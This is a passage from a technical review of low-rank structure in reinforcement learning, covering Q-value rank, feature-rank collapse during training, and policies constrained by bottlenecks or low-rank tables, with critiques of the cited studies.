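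Sam and colleagues also tested how much low rank helps an algorithm learn the Q-values. With 100 million samples, the largest error in any entry was 0.07 for their low-rank version of value iteration and 0.23 for the ordinary version. When they used Soft-Impute for the completion instead, the largest error was 0.45, worse than with no completion. The benefit of low rank therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. Even an error of 0.07 is larger than the highest travel cost, so the estimates could still get the location-dependent part of the decision wrong.

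### Learning with a fixed number of modes

Rozada, Tenorio and Marques (2021), in *Low-rank State-action Value-function Approximation*, fixed the maximum rank in advance. Their agent stores M numbers for each state and M for each action, and multiplies the two lists to get a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = L(s, 1)R(1, a) + … + L(s, M)R(M, a)

Ordinary tabular Q-learning updates one cell of the table after each step. The low-rank version updates all M numbers for the current state and all M for the chosen action, which changes a whole row and a whole column. This means it can learn faster if M modes are enough for good decisions.

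In FrozenLake, a grid world with 16 states and four actions, a rank of 2 was enough to reach the optimal solution, and the agent needed fewer episodes than ordinary Q-learning. The rank-2 version stored 40 values instead of 64, but a table with four columns has a rank of at most 4, so this result is not very surprising.

The pendulum task is a better test, with 2,121 states and 41 actions. The full table has 86,961 entries, while the rank-3 version stores 6,486 numbers. Low-rank agents learned faster than ordinary Q-learning on the full table and achieved lower costs within the training time. The best agent had rank 10, but its rearranged 295-by-295 table mixed state and action coordinates, so its modes don't correspond to patterns of action.

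Rozada and colleagues also applied the SVD to the table produced by ordinary Q-learning. The first three singular values accounted for more than 80% of the variance, which they take as evidence that the solution is inherently low-rank. An 80% threshold is much weaker than the usual 99%. If the share refers to squared singular values, discarding the other 20% would leave an error of up to 45% of the table's size. Some of the discarded part may be noise, because Q-learning estimates each cell separately and visits many of them rarely.

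On Acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent must swing up, the full table would have more than 20 million entries. A rearranged table of rank 2 needs only 18,078 numbers, and the agent learned to solve the task with it. A DQN with a similar number of parameters found a better solution. The rank may have been too low, or the learning method may have been less effective. Comparing several ranks would help distinguish these explanations.

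*On Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Problems in High-dimension* (Madhushani, Dey and colleagues, 2020) assumes low rank, citing the results of Yang and colleagues, and uses matrix completion to balance a double pendulum on a cart. Completion recovered the Q-values well from far fewer samples, but this is poor evidence that a few modes are enough for delicate control. The Q-matrix has 15,625 rows but only 10 columns, and the grid allows just five values for each angle. The reward as printed, cos⁴(15θ₁) + cos⁴(15θ₂), is also as high when both poles hang down as when they stand upright.

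### The missing measurement

Yang et al., Sang et al. and Sam et al. all computed their ranks from raw Q-values. Subtracting each state's mean or measuring the rank of the advantages would have shown how much of the low rank comes from the overall level of each state's Q-values. That measurement is missing for both the Atari agents and the robots.

The centred rank would be easy to measure with the steps that the previous section suggested for a policy's logits. It would be even easier for a dueling DQN, whose network already has a separate output for the differences between actions. If Frostbite still had a rank of about 2 out of 17 after centring, that would be strong evidence for a few dominant patterns of preference. A rank of 12 would mean that the original figure mostly reflected the level shared by all actions.

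The centred rank could also be lower than the raw one. In a game where the level varies a lot between states but the agent always prefers the same actions by the same amounts, the raw matrix can need two modes while the centred one needs only one.

### Fine detail that networks miss

A trained network's Q-function may also be simpler than the true Q-function of its policy. Neural networks tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) argue that value functions contain fine detail that ordinary networks underfit.

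A standard approximation for very wide networks explains why this happens. During training, the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is the number of training steps, η is the learning rate and λ measures how readily the network fits that pattern. Rapidly varying patterns tend to have a small λ. If λ is a hundred times smaller, the network needs a hundred times as many steps to reduce the error by the same factor. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal address this by converting the network's inputs into waves of different frequencies, and report faster learning on continuous control tasks.

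Fine detail doesn't necessarily mean high rank. The function sin(50s) × a varies rapidly with the state s, but as a table of states by actions a, it has rank one. Even cos(50(s − a)), which varies rapidly with both s and a, has rank two. Detail that is the same for every action changes only the overall level of a state's values, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Evidence of spectral bias therefore doesn't by itself refute the low-rank claim.

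Low ranks in trained networks are harder to interpret because smooth functions tend to have a low approximate rank. A network that misses fine detail can therefore have a lower rank than the values it is meant to approximate, which could partly explain the fall in rank that Sang and colleagues observed. The learned Q-function is still the right one to measure when explaining what a DQN does, because the agent uses it to choose actions. The true values matter more for conclusions about the task, but researchers can compute them only for small problems.

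In some of those small problems, the rank is low even without a neural network. The low pendulum ranks reported earlier came from value iteration on a table, and Yang and colleagues got a rank of 4 for Mountain Car the same way. Spectral bias can't explain these results, although the level of value still could.

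## The rank of a network's internal features

The Q-matrix of an 18-action game has at most 18 modes, but a network may compute it from 512 features. The rank of those features often falls during training. In some agents the decline only removes directions that the task doesn't need, while in others it continues until the agent acts the same way in every state.

### Following the features through training

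A researcher forms the feature matrix by running a batch of states through the network and recording the activations of the last hidden layer, with one row per state and one column per unit. If the network also takes the action as an input, each row corresponds to a state–action pair. Repeating this at intervals gives a curve of rank against training time. The matrix needs at least as many rows as columns, because otherwise the batch size limits the rank.

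In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) plotted such curves for agents that learn a Q-function. They measured the approximate rank, which they call the "effective rank", using unsquared singular values and a 99% threshold. They studied DQNs on Atari games, SAC on simulated robots, and a small gridworld whose optimal Q-values they could compute exactly.

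The first experiments used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. After an initial period of learning, the rank fell in all three settings. On Atari it often ended between 20 and 100 out of 512, and the agents' scores generally fell with it. The rank still declined with four times as much data, and with CQL, an algorithm designed for cases where the agent's choices differ from those in the recorded data.

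Agents that gather their own experience showed the same problem when they reused it heavily. A DQN normally makes one update for every four steps in an Atari game. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of updates per step, the rank fell sooner and scores were lower. They call this implicit under-parameterisation because a large network comes to behave like a much smaller one without any explicit constraint.

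A rank of 20 to 100 may be too low for a learning agent, even in a game with at most 18 actions. With a linear last layer, 18 features are enough for any single Q-function, since they could be the 18 Q-values. But the agent's Q-function keeps changing, and spare directions in the features make the next one easier to fit. In the gridworld, Kumar and colleagues tried to reproduce the optimal Q-values as a weighted sum of the features. The error rose steadily as the rank fell, and by the end of training the features could not predict the optimal values at all.

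### How bootstrapping could lower the rank

Kumar and colleagues blame bootstrapping, which means training a network towards targets computed from its own earlier estimates. They propose roughly this process:

1. The algorithm computes the targets from the network's current estimates.
2. Gradient descent fits the network to these targets, but reproduces strong patterns better than weak ones.
3. The algorithm computes new targets from the fitted network, so they contain the weak patterns only in reduced form.
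4. The next fit reduces the weak patterns again.

A simplified version of one of their models shows how much this can matter. Suppose a pattern of reward r persists from step to step and each fit captures 95% of the pattern in the targets. If γ is 0.99, the true value is 100r. The network's value q settles where

q = 0.95 × (r + 0.99q)

which gives about 16r. Had the network learned from the true values instead, the same 5% loss would have left it at 95r.

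The preference for strong patterns comes from a model of deep networks without nonlinearities. Each pattern's strength is a singular value σ of the map from inputs to features. In a network with N layers, σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/(N − 1)) times the error gradient along that pattern. Under the same gradient, a pattern of strength 1 therefore grows ten times as fast as one of strength 0.1 with three layers, and about 32 times as fast with five.

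The proof that these losses accumulate is less convincing. It assumes that each fit minimises the error plus a penalty proportional to the rank. Rewards and transitions can add new patterns to the targets, but near the final solution the targets hardly differ from the current values, so nothing offsets the penalty and the rank falls. The conclusion follows mostly from this penalty, which stands in for the real behaviour of gradient descent. The exact form of that behaviour is unknown.

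In another theorem, they show that the singular values of the matrix that converts rewards into Q-values become more unequal over successive rounds of bootstrapping. They interpret this as a loss of expressive power, but it also happens when every fit is perfect and the algorithm is converging on the correct values. The matrix is then 1 + γP + γ²P² + …, where P averages values over the next state. With γ = 0.9, the factor by which the matrix scales a pattern that P leaves unchanged grows from 1 towards 10, while the factor for a pattern that P averages away stays at 1.

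Their controlled experiments are better evidence. The rank still fell when they restarted the network from random weights before every fit, which rules out damage that builds up in the weights. It also fell when the agent only evaluated a fixed policy. It did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns, the total reward that actually followed each action, or when they trained directly on the optimal Q-values in the gridworld.

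Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty on the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values of the features, which keeps the rank up. With 5% of the recorded Atari data, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%, and CQL in 11, with a median gain of 14.1%. In online training, the median score rose by 20.6% for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, but fell by 11.5% for DQN. They acknowledge that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the underlying cause.

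### Low rank with high scores

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested whether the link between rank and performance holds more widely. Among Atari agents trained with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, higher rank went with higher scores. When they added other models and a much wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features matched the best scores from the narrow comparison, while others played badly despite having high rank.

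The relationship between rank and performance depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, whereas tanh squeezes its input smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. Gulcehre and colleagues trained agents with 256 configurations on two games, Asterix and Gravitar. Rank correlated strongly with score for ReLU networks but not for tanh networks. On Gravitar, ReLU agents above the bottom quarter in rank had normalised scores 1.65 higher on average than the rest. For tanh agents the difference was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67 but didn't reliably improve performance.

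Dead units explain part of this difference. A ReLU unit is dead if its input is negative in every state, so that it always outputs zero and gradient descent can no longer adjust it. Its column in the feature matrix is zero, so the rank can't exceed the number of live units. High learning rates produce more dead units, and the number of dead units at the end of training correlated strongly with the rank.

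Gulcehre and colleagues also compared DQN with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the actions in the recorded data. The DQN had a much lower feature rank but scored higher, and it kept more of its score when the researchers shifted or rescaled the images. High rank therefore isn't necessary for good or robust play. The comparison doesn't show that low rank caused the advantage, because the training objective differed too. Rank also collapsed in behaviour cloning at high learning rates, so bootstrapping, which behaviour cloning doesn't use, can't be the only cause of the collapse.

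The rank also depends on when in training it is measured. In ReLU agents it dropped to a small number, sometimes a single digit, within a handful of updates, while the agent knew only simple behaviours. It then rose as the agent learned more complex ones. With long enough training it often fell again, sometimes to 1, and the score usually fell with it. A low rank can therefore mean that an agent has barely started learning or that its performance has collapsed. In the game Ice Hockey, where most of the recorded data came from near-random play, the agent never got past the early low-rank stage.

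These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues if only an extreme collapse in rank is harmful. Gulcehre and colleagues found poor performance only when the rank was extremely low, at least when they varied learning rates and batch sizes in ReLU networks.

### When a policy network collapses

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found the same decline in PPO, which trains a policy directly. Their agents used separate networks for the policy and for estimating values. The rank of the policy network's features fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight robot experiments (four robots, each with two activation functions). Returns collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots. Moalla and colleagues square the singular values when computing rank, so their ranks aren't comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues.

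PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes several training passes over it. More passes made the collapse happen sooner, but it also happened with fewer passes if training went on long enough. The policy network can collapse while the value network still has a high rank, as happened in the game Phoenix.

In a fully collapsed agent, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so the output depended only on constant biases. The agent chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. The table of those probabilities has exactly one mode, so truncating it to that mode would change neither the agent's behaviour nor its return. The collapsed agent therefore passes every test of the low-rank claim, but only because it no longer responds to the state.

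PPO's limit on policy changes should prevent such a collapse, and Moalla and colleagues explain why it fails. In each state, PPO stops pushing an action's probability up once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a limit, say 1.2. This works only if an update for one state has little effect on others. Suppose the features have collapsed to a single number, which is 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and the agent starts with probability 0.5 for each of two actions. If updates for x raise the first action's probability there to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, they also raise it to about 0.69 in y, a ratio of 1.38, even though PPO made no update for y.

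To slow the decline, Moalla and colleagues penalised changes between successive policies in the inputs to the last hidden layer's units. The penalty raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units, and prevented the collapse in performance in the games Phoenix and NameThisGame.

They also let the policy and value networks share all layers except the last. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, this removed both the highest and the lowest ranks, and the weakest runs improved. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the rank and performance both collapsed completely. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when they hid 90% of the rewards. Sharing layers can therefore remove directions that are unneeded in one task but useful in another.

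It is uncertain how far these findings extend. Moalla and colleagues used fairly small networks without memory, normalisation layers or weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights). There is also evidence that the cause depends on the algorithm. In *Value-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Explicit Regularization*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) argue that gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions, which helps in supervised learning, can be harmful in offline reinforcement learning. Moalla and colleagues note that the specific effect identified in that paper doesn't arise when an agent learns from experience generated by its current policy, as in PPO. More recently, Todorov and Sabatelli found that fixed orthogonal bottlenecks are associated with higher effective rank, so restricting the number of dimensions doesn't have to cause collapse.

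### Features that contract to the number of outputs

Features can also lose most of their dimensions in a network that performs its task well. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate experts by regression, minimising the squared difference between the network's actions and the expert's. In three of their tasks, the expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning to control a simulated robot. In another, a network learned to reproduce a human driver's speed and steering from camera images.

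The features contracted to about as many dimensions as the network had outputs. The 256 features ended up close to a plane for the robots Swimmer and Reacher, which have two torques each, and close to a three-dimensional subspace for Hopper, which has three. Andriopoulos and colleagues call this neural regression collapse, after a similar effect in networks that sort inputs into classes.

Weight decay causes the features to contract to one direction per output. Any part of the features that the last layer does not use has no effect on the output, but the network needs nonzero weights to produce it. Removing that part lowers the weight penalty without reducing accuracy. With no weight decay, the features did not contract.

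Andriopoulos and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which training can set the features to any values, with one penalty on the features and another on the last layer's weights. If the product c of the two penalty strengths is small enough, every optimal solution uses exactly one dimension per output. If c exceeds the variance of the expert's actions in some direction, the network predicts only the average in that direction. The smallest such variance is 0.0097 for Reacher and 0.215 for Hopper, so in this model c = 0.1 would remove a dimension from Reacher's predicted actions but none from Hopper's.

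A feature rank of two in Swimmer reflects its two torques and the weight penalty. This kind of reduction in rank is very weak evidence that a policy is simple, because even a single mode can contain a complicated pattern over states.

A follow-up, *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025), found that contracted networks made larger errors on new data in five robot tasks. It explains this with the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which points can vary along a surface that may be curved. The paper estimates this dimension from the ratio of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. The median ratio is 2 for points along a curve and about 1.12 for points that fill six dimensions.

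HalfCheetah has six torques, and the expert's actions have an intrinsic dimension of about 5.3. In one contracted network, the features had an intrinsic dimension of only 3.6. In some Swimmer networks, the features lay on a single curve in a plane, so the network could not vary the two torques independently. The SVD does not reveal this loss because a curved line in a plane still has rank two. Among networks whose features had at least as many intrinsic dimensions as the actions, reducing the features' intrinsic dimension sometimes improved accuracy, mainly when data were scarce or noisy.

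### Telling a simple task from a damaged network

A low feature rank can mean that the task needs few dimensions or that the network has lost the ability to learn. Rank alone can't separate these cases because, as Gulcehre and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which differences between states the network ignores. Other measurements on the same network can:

| Measurement | If the task needs few dimensions | If the network has lost the ability to learn |
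|---|---|---|
| Return during training | Stays high as the rank falls | Falls and doesn't recover |
| Dead units | Few, or no effect on performance | Most or all of the layer |
| Action probabilities across states | Still differ where the task requires it | Become nearly identical |
| Retraining on new targets | Works about as well as before | Leaves a much larger error |

In the most direct test, Moalla and colleagues trained saved copies of an agent's network, each for a fixed number of steps, to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. The remaining error, called capacity loss, rose sharply around the collapse. This is a sign that the network had lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning, which explains why the agents didn't recover.

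Retraining the whole network is important. The gridworld test of Kumar and colleagues kept the features fixed and fitted only a weighted sum of them. A healthy imitation network with two feature dimensions would also fail that test on most new targets, but its earlier layers might be able to learn new features if training resumed.

Comparing the rank with the number of outputs can also help flag problems. Moalla and colleagues suggest that trouble on Atari begins at single-digit ranks, which may be related to the number of actions, but they say the boundary is hard to draw. For imitation, the intrinsic dimension of the expert's actions is a better threshold, because features with a lower intrinsic dimension can't reproduce all the variation in those actions.

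None of these indicators works well in every setting. Gulcehre and colleagues tried choosing a DQN's learning rate without running the agent, by picking the one that gave either the highest feature rank or the fewest dead units. After two million updates, the average regret (the shortfall from the best choice) was 0.24 for rank and 0.45 for dead units. After 20 million, it was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units.

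Lost plasticity also matters less if the goal is to explain a finished policy. A network that can no longer learn may still act well while its weights stay fixed, and its actions may still follow a few patterns worth interpreting. For that goal, the policy's return and how its actions differ between states are more informative than the retraining test.

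## Training agents under a low-rank or low-dimensional constraint

Researchers can also impose a low-rank or low-dimensional constraint on an agent before training and measure how much reward it still earns. If it earns as much as an unconstrained agent, the task has a good policy that satisfies the constraint, though an unconstrained agent might not learn one. Suppose a task has eight states and eight actions, and every action earns a reward of 1 in every state. Always taking action 1 is a rank-one policy, and taking the action with the same number as the state is a rank-eight policy. Both are optimal, so an agent limited to rank one would earn full reward, but an unconstrained agent could learn either.

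A drop in reward is also ambiguous, because it may mean that no good policy satisfies the constraint or just that the constraint makes training harder.

### A bottleneck between encoder and heads

In the design of Todorov and Sabatelli, introduced in the first section, a fixed matrix B reduces the encoder's output z from D numbers to k:

h = Bᵀz

Only h reaches the heads, the final parts of the network, which compute the policy and the value function. The k columns of B have length one and are at right angles, so BᵀB is the identity matrix. The researchers draw B at random before training and keep it fixed, while the encoder and the heads learn as usual.

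Their theoretical result assumes linear realisability. Let φ(s) be the D numbers that enter the encoder's last layer. The assumption is that some matrix Θ turns them into the optimal values exactly:

V*(s) = Θφ(s)

Let r be the rank of Θ. The proposition is that if k ≥ r, a network with the bottleneck can still represent V* exactly, and gradient descent trains it just as it would train a network whose last encoder layer had only k outputs.

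For the first part, a matrix of rank r can be written as a product LR, where R has r rows. If k = r, the encoder's last layer can have the weights W = BR. The bottleneck then outputs BᵀBRφ(s) = Rφ(s), which a linear head can multiply by L to get V*. If k is larger than r, the extra dimensions can stay at zero.

The second part holds because W affects the network's output only through the product A = BᵀW. A gradient step of size η on W changes A by −ηBᵀB times the gradient with respect to A. Since BᵀB is the identity, A changes exactly as if it were being trained directly. In theory, the fixed projection is therefore equivalent to an ordinary narrow layer under plain gradient descent. The Meta-World experiments described below used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the equivalence may not hold there.

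### What the proposition leaves open

The rank r of Θ can't exceed its number of outputs. A state-value function has one output, so r is at most 1, and the proposition implies that one dimension is enough for it in any task that meets the assumption. The assumption is easy to meet, because a sufficiently flexible encoder could compute V* as one of the entries of φ.

Todorov and Sabatelli treat their experiments as a test of the assumption that values have an approximately low-rank linear structure in the learned features. They argue that small bottlenecks would otherwise have to reduce performance. But the encoder learns with the bottleneck in place and can adapt its features to it, so good performance is weak evidence about the features the same encoder would learn without the bottleneck.

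The proposition doesn't cover the policy either, but similar reasoning gives an upper bound. A bottleneck of p + 1 dimensions is always enough for an agent that computes p torques and one value, since the encoder could compute the mean torques and the value and pass them through. A threshold below p + 1 would therefore be more informative than one at p + 1.

Even then, a policy with a low-dimensional bottleneck could have many modes, because the heads can be nonlinear. In the robot experiments, each head has two layers of width 128. Suppose a robot with 17 torques repeats a fixed gait. One number, its position in the cycle, determines all the torques, so a one-dimensional bottleneck could be enough. But if each torque follows its own curve over the cycle, the table of torques by state can have 17 modes.

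### How many dimensions the agents needed

The researchers ran each configuration ten times and compared interquartile means, which are averages over the middle half of the runs. They used the training settings that worked best for the unconstrained agent, so any bias from tuning should favour that agent.

In the two Classic Control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, DQN agents needed two dimensions. With only one, they performed much worse or failed, and using more than two brought no further benefit.

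The CartPole agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, and the listed settings give its Q-head no hidden layers. If the head is therefore linear, two dimensions are enough to carry both Q-values unchanged, which makes the CartPole result less surprising. One dimension fails because a pole leaning left is worth as much as one leaning equally far right but needs the opposite push. With a single number h, both Q-values are straight-line functions of h, and so is their average. Unless that average is the same in every state, two states with the same average must have the same h and therefore the same preferred push. Acrobot has three actions, so two dimensions are only one fewer than its number of Q-values.

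In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, PPO agents matched the baseline with one to three dimensions, depending on the game. A single dimension can support many actions even if the policy head is linear, because each logit is then a linear function of the feature h, and a different logit can be highest in each interval of h. This is how one feature was enough for the 100-state matching task, even though its policy has 100 equal modes.

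Todorov and Sabatelli also plotted the two-dimensional bottleneck values for Acrobot and for Freeway, a MinAtar game about crossing a road. The points formed a thin curved band, and the agent's value estimate changed smoothly along it. States where the agent chose different actions fell into partly overlapping regions. With a three-dimensional bottleneck, the points stayed close to a two-dimensional surface, and the small variation in the extra direction was not strongly related to value. The axes had no recognisable meaning.

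Larger tasks needed more dimensions. The paper's appendix lists one bottleneck size that was too small for each task and one that was large enough, so the threshold is somewhere between them. The table below adds the usual number of actions for each Atari game and the number of torques for each robot:

| Task | Actions or torques | Too few dimensions | Enough dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 18 | 1 | 2 |
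| Battle Zone | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Name This Game | 6 | 8 | 64 |
| Phoenix | 8 | 8 | 128 |
| Q*bert | 6 | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Pusher | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 6 | 18 |

These numbers are small compared with the encoder's width (512 for Atari and 256 for the robots), but 128 is still a quarter of 512, so the compression is not extreme.

Representing every Q-value takes at most one dimension per action, but agents in some games needed more. Q*bert and Name This Game each have six actions, yet eight dimensions were too few, and the Phoenix agent did badly with as many dimensions as actions. These agents had enough dimensions to represent the finished Q-function, so they probably needed the extra ones to learn, perhaps because their Q-functions kept changing during training. The thresholds for these games therefore overstate how many dimensions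 the final policy needs.

Double Dunk and Battle Zone are better evidence for simple solutions, because two dimensions were enough for Double Dunk and eight for Battle Zone, although each game has 18 actions. If the head is linear, the Double Dunk agent's Q-matrix has at most three modes, one of which is a constant for each action.

Every size listed as sufficient for the robots is at least p + 1, and Humanoid's is exactly p + 1, or 18. A bottleneck of these sizes need not restrict the policy at all. The real thresholds may be lower, but the listed sizes don't show that a robot's torques follow fewer patterns than it has joints.

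On some tasks, performance levelled off near the lower end of the baseline's confidence interval, while agents with moderate bottlenecks slightly outperformed the baseline on Reacher. Ten runs may be too few to detect small but real differences.

In Meta-World MT10, one agent must do ten robot-arm tasks. A PPO agent with a 24-dimensional bottleneck did modestly better than the baseline. The comparison includes only one bottleneck size, so it does not establish 24 as a threshold. Todorov and Sabatelli regard the improvement as a secondary effect, possibly due to less interference between tasks.

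They also varied the width of the encoder's last layer for Humanoid with the bottleneck fixed at eight dimensions. Performance barely changed, apart from slightly lower returns at very large widths such as 1,024. They take this as a sign that the environment matters more than the size of the network. But if the eight-dimensional bottleneck limits the agent, widening the layer before it wouldn't help much. A stronger test would be to find the smallest sufficient bottleneck at each width.

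### Orthonormal, Gaussian and trained projections

To show that orthogonality matters, Todorov and Sabatelli compared their projection on Humanoid with a fixed matrix of standard Gaussian entries, again with k = 8. The Gaussian version's features grew rapidly and its returns were lower. They explain that BᵀB is not the identity for the Gaussian matrix, so updates are larger in some directions than in others.

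Most of the difference probably comes from scale. For a 256-by-8 Gaussian matrix, BᵀB stretches each direction by a factor of about 170 to 350. These factors differ from each other by only about a factor of two, but they are all around 256 times larger than in the orthonormal case, which under plain gradient descent acts like raising the learning rate by the same amount. Dividing the Gaussian matrix by 16, the square root of 256, would remove the difference in scale and show how much orthogonality contributes.

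Letting the agent train the projection helped slightly on Humanoid when the bottleneck was small and made no difference when it was larger. In Phoenix, trained projections became unstable at larger sizes and could ruin performance, and effective rank fell sharply at the same time. The high effective rank of the fixed projections, mentioned in the previous section, is relative to their size, so it is partly due to their being small. An agent that uses six directions equally fills 75% of an eight-dimensional bottleneck but only 2% of a 256-dimensional layer. The unconstrained agents had a comparatively low effective rank and still learned well.

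### Policies stored as low-rank tables

A bottleneck limits the heads' input, but they can still compute a complicated function of that input. Another approach replaces the network with a low-rank table, which limits the policy's outputs directly.

Rozada and Marques did this for policies with one continuous action. The agent learns two thin matrices whose product is the table of mean actions described in the first section, with one group of state coordinates along the rows and the other along the columns. They compared it with neural networks trained by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, after an exhaustive search for the smallest fully connected network that could solve each task. The returns are medians over 100 runs:

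| Task | Parameters, low-rank | Parameters, network | Return, low-rank | Return, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 160 | 4,098 | 99.34 | 98.81 |
| Acrobot | 16 | 386 | 94.45 | 94.25 |
| Goddard rocket | 80 | 1,282 | 1.17 | 1.16 |

In the last task, where a rocket has to climb as high as possible, the low-rank agent took about 7,000 episodes to reach a steady return, compared with 22,000 for the network. It was about five times faster on the pendulum but only slightly faster on Acrobot.

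An N-by-M table stored as two matrices with K patterns takes K(N + M) parameters, and its rank can't exceed K, N or M. The rank is therefore at most the square root of half the number of parameters, which limits it to 8 for the pendulum, 6 for the rocket and 2 for Acrobot. With only 16 parameters, the Acrobot table also has at most 64 cells, so the agent can distinguish at most 64 situations. A very simple policy can evidently solve this task, but the coarse grid may matter as much as the low rank. Training a full table on the same grid would separate the two effects.

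Rozada and colleagues extended the comparison to tensors, where each state coordinate has its own index. The number of parameters then grows with the sum of the grid sizes instead of their product. Each step of experience adjusts the parameters for the current value of every coordinate, which changes the policy in all states that share any of those values. This could explain why such agents often learn quickly.

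The experiments compared tensor policies with neural networks on the pendulum and Mountain Car, with both continuous and discrete actions, using three training algorithms, including PPO. They used the most compact tensor and network found to earn high returns, and each combination was run 100 times. The tensors needed fewer parameters in every case and usually learned faster. Networks earned marginally higher returns on the continuous pendulum with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and on the discrete pendulum with PPO. The network also learned faster on the discrete pendulum with TRPO. Linear policies built on fixed bell-shaped features had even fewer parameters, but generally learned more slowly and earned lower returns.

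Another test used a wireless transmitter that has to divide power between two channels while managing a battery and a queue of packets. The state has six coordinates and the action has two. The tensor policy reached a steady return much sooner than the network with only modestly fewer parameters, so the parameter saving alone is less likely to explain the speed.

The paper includes a proof that training with a simplified version of the method approaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the expected return. The policy at that point can still be poor, so the proof doesn't establish that low rank is sufficient for any task.

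For the pendulum, Rozada and colleagues trained tensor policies and also decomposed the outputs of unconstrained PPO networks. Comparing the actions of the tensor policies and the PPO networks in the same states would have shown whether the networks had learned something close to the tensor policies or had earned a similar return in a different way.

### A rank limit on action probabilities

The tables above don't pair states with actions when there is a single continuous action. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *A space-decoupling framework for optimization on bounded-rank matrices with orthogonally invariant constraints*, work with a table that does. Each row is a state, each column is an action, and the probability is the square of an entry in another table X:

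π(a|s) = X(s, a)²

Each row of X has length one, so its squared entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. They therefore give valid action probabilities in each state, whereas an ordinary truncated probability table may not be a valid policy. X also has rank at most r. The matrices that satisfy both conditions form a set with sharp corners, where gradient methods can get stuck. To avoid this, the method adds a second matrix that records which directions the rows of X may not use. The pairs of matrices form a smooth curved surface that gradient steps can follow.

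The authors discretised two control tasks and compared their method with ordinary tabular REINFORCE and Q-learning, averaging rewards over ten runs:

| Method | Pendulum, parameters | Pendulum, reward | Mountain Car, parameters | Mountain Car, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 86,961 | −0.94 | 582,096 | 96.99 |
| Q-learning | 86,961 | −0.75 | 582,096 | 83.95 |
| Low-rank, r = 5 | 10,810 | −0.73 | 15,485 | 88.31 |
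| Low-rank, r = 10 | 21,620 | −0.58 | 30,970 | 86.44 |
| Low-rank, r = 15 | 32,430 | −0.83 | 46,455 | 78.23 |

On the pendulum, all three low-rank agents did better than REINFORCE, and those with r = 5 and r = 10 also did better than Q-learning. On Mountain Car, REINFORCE did best. The agent there earns 100 for reaching the flag and loses reward for the force it uses. If every run reached the flag, the force penalty was about 11.7 for the agent with r = 5 and about 3 for the REINFORCE agent, so the "slightly" lower reward that Yang, Gao and Yuan describe reflects a penalty almost four times as large.

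The rewards for Mountain Car fall as the allowed rank rises. Since an agent with r = 15 can represent every policy available to one with r = 5, the best possible reward can't fall. The decline must come from training or from chance variation between runs. All three ranks were trained with the same learning rate on each task, which may have suited some of them better than others.

Limiting the rank of X to r is also a looser constraint than limiting the rank of the policy to r. Squaring a sum of r products produces up to r(r + 1)/2 different products, so the probability table can have rank up to 15 when r is 5, and up to 55 when r is 10. The pendulum task has only 41 actions, so r = 10 does not limit the rank of the policy.

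The limit is much stricter for a policy that always takes a single action in each state. The rank of X is then the number of different actions the agent uses, as it is for the probability table of a greedy policy, so an agent with r = 5 can use at most five actions. Mountain Car offers 201 levels of force, but pushing hard in one of two directions is enough to climb the hill. The result for r = 5 fits a task where an agent can do well with only a few actions, though the constrained agents may lack the finer choice between forces.

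### Linear policies and intrinsic dimension

Earlier research limited the policy's parameters instead of its rank. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies for simulated robots, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the robot's observations. Hopper has 11 observations and three torques, so its policy needs 33 weights, plus any constants. These policies were competitive with neural networks on standard tasks. They also found that standard training produced policies that worked only near their usual trajectories, and that training from more varied starting states made policies more robust. Success on the usual benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to how complex a policy needs to be under other conditions.

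Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, dropped policy gradients. Their method tries random changes to the weights and shifts them in the directions that give higher reward. On Humanoid, a linear policy mapping 376 observations to 17 torques, with 6,392 weights, reached an average reward of about 11,600, compared with the 6,000 then used as a threshold for solving the task.

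A linear policy can still use every available mode. For Humanoid, its table of torques has 17 columns, so its rank can be up to 17. But the policy is easy to decompose, since the SVD of its weight matrix pairs patterns of observations directly with patterns of torques. Running the robot with a truncated SVD would show how many of the 17 pairs the policy needs.

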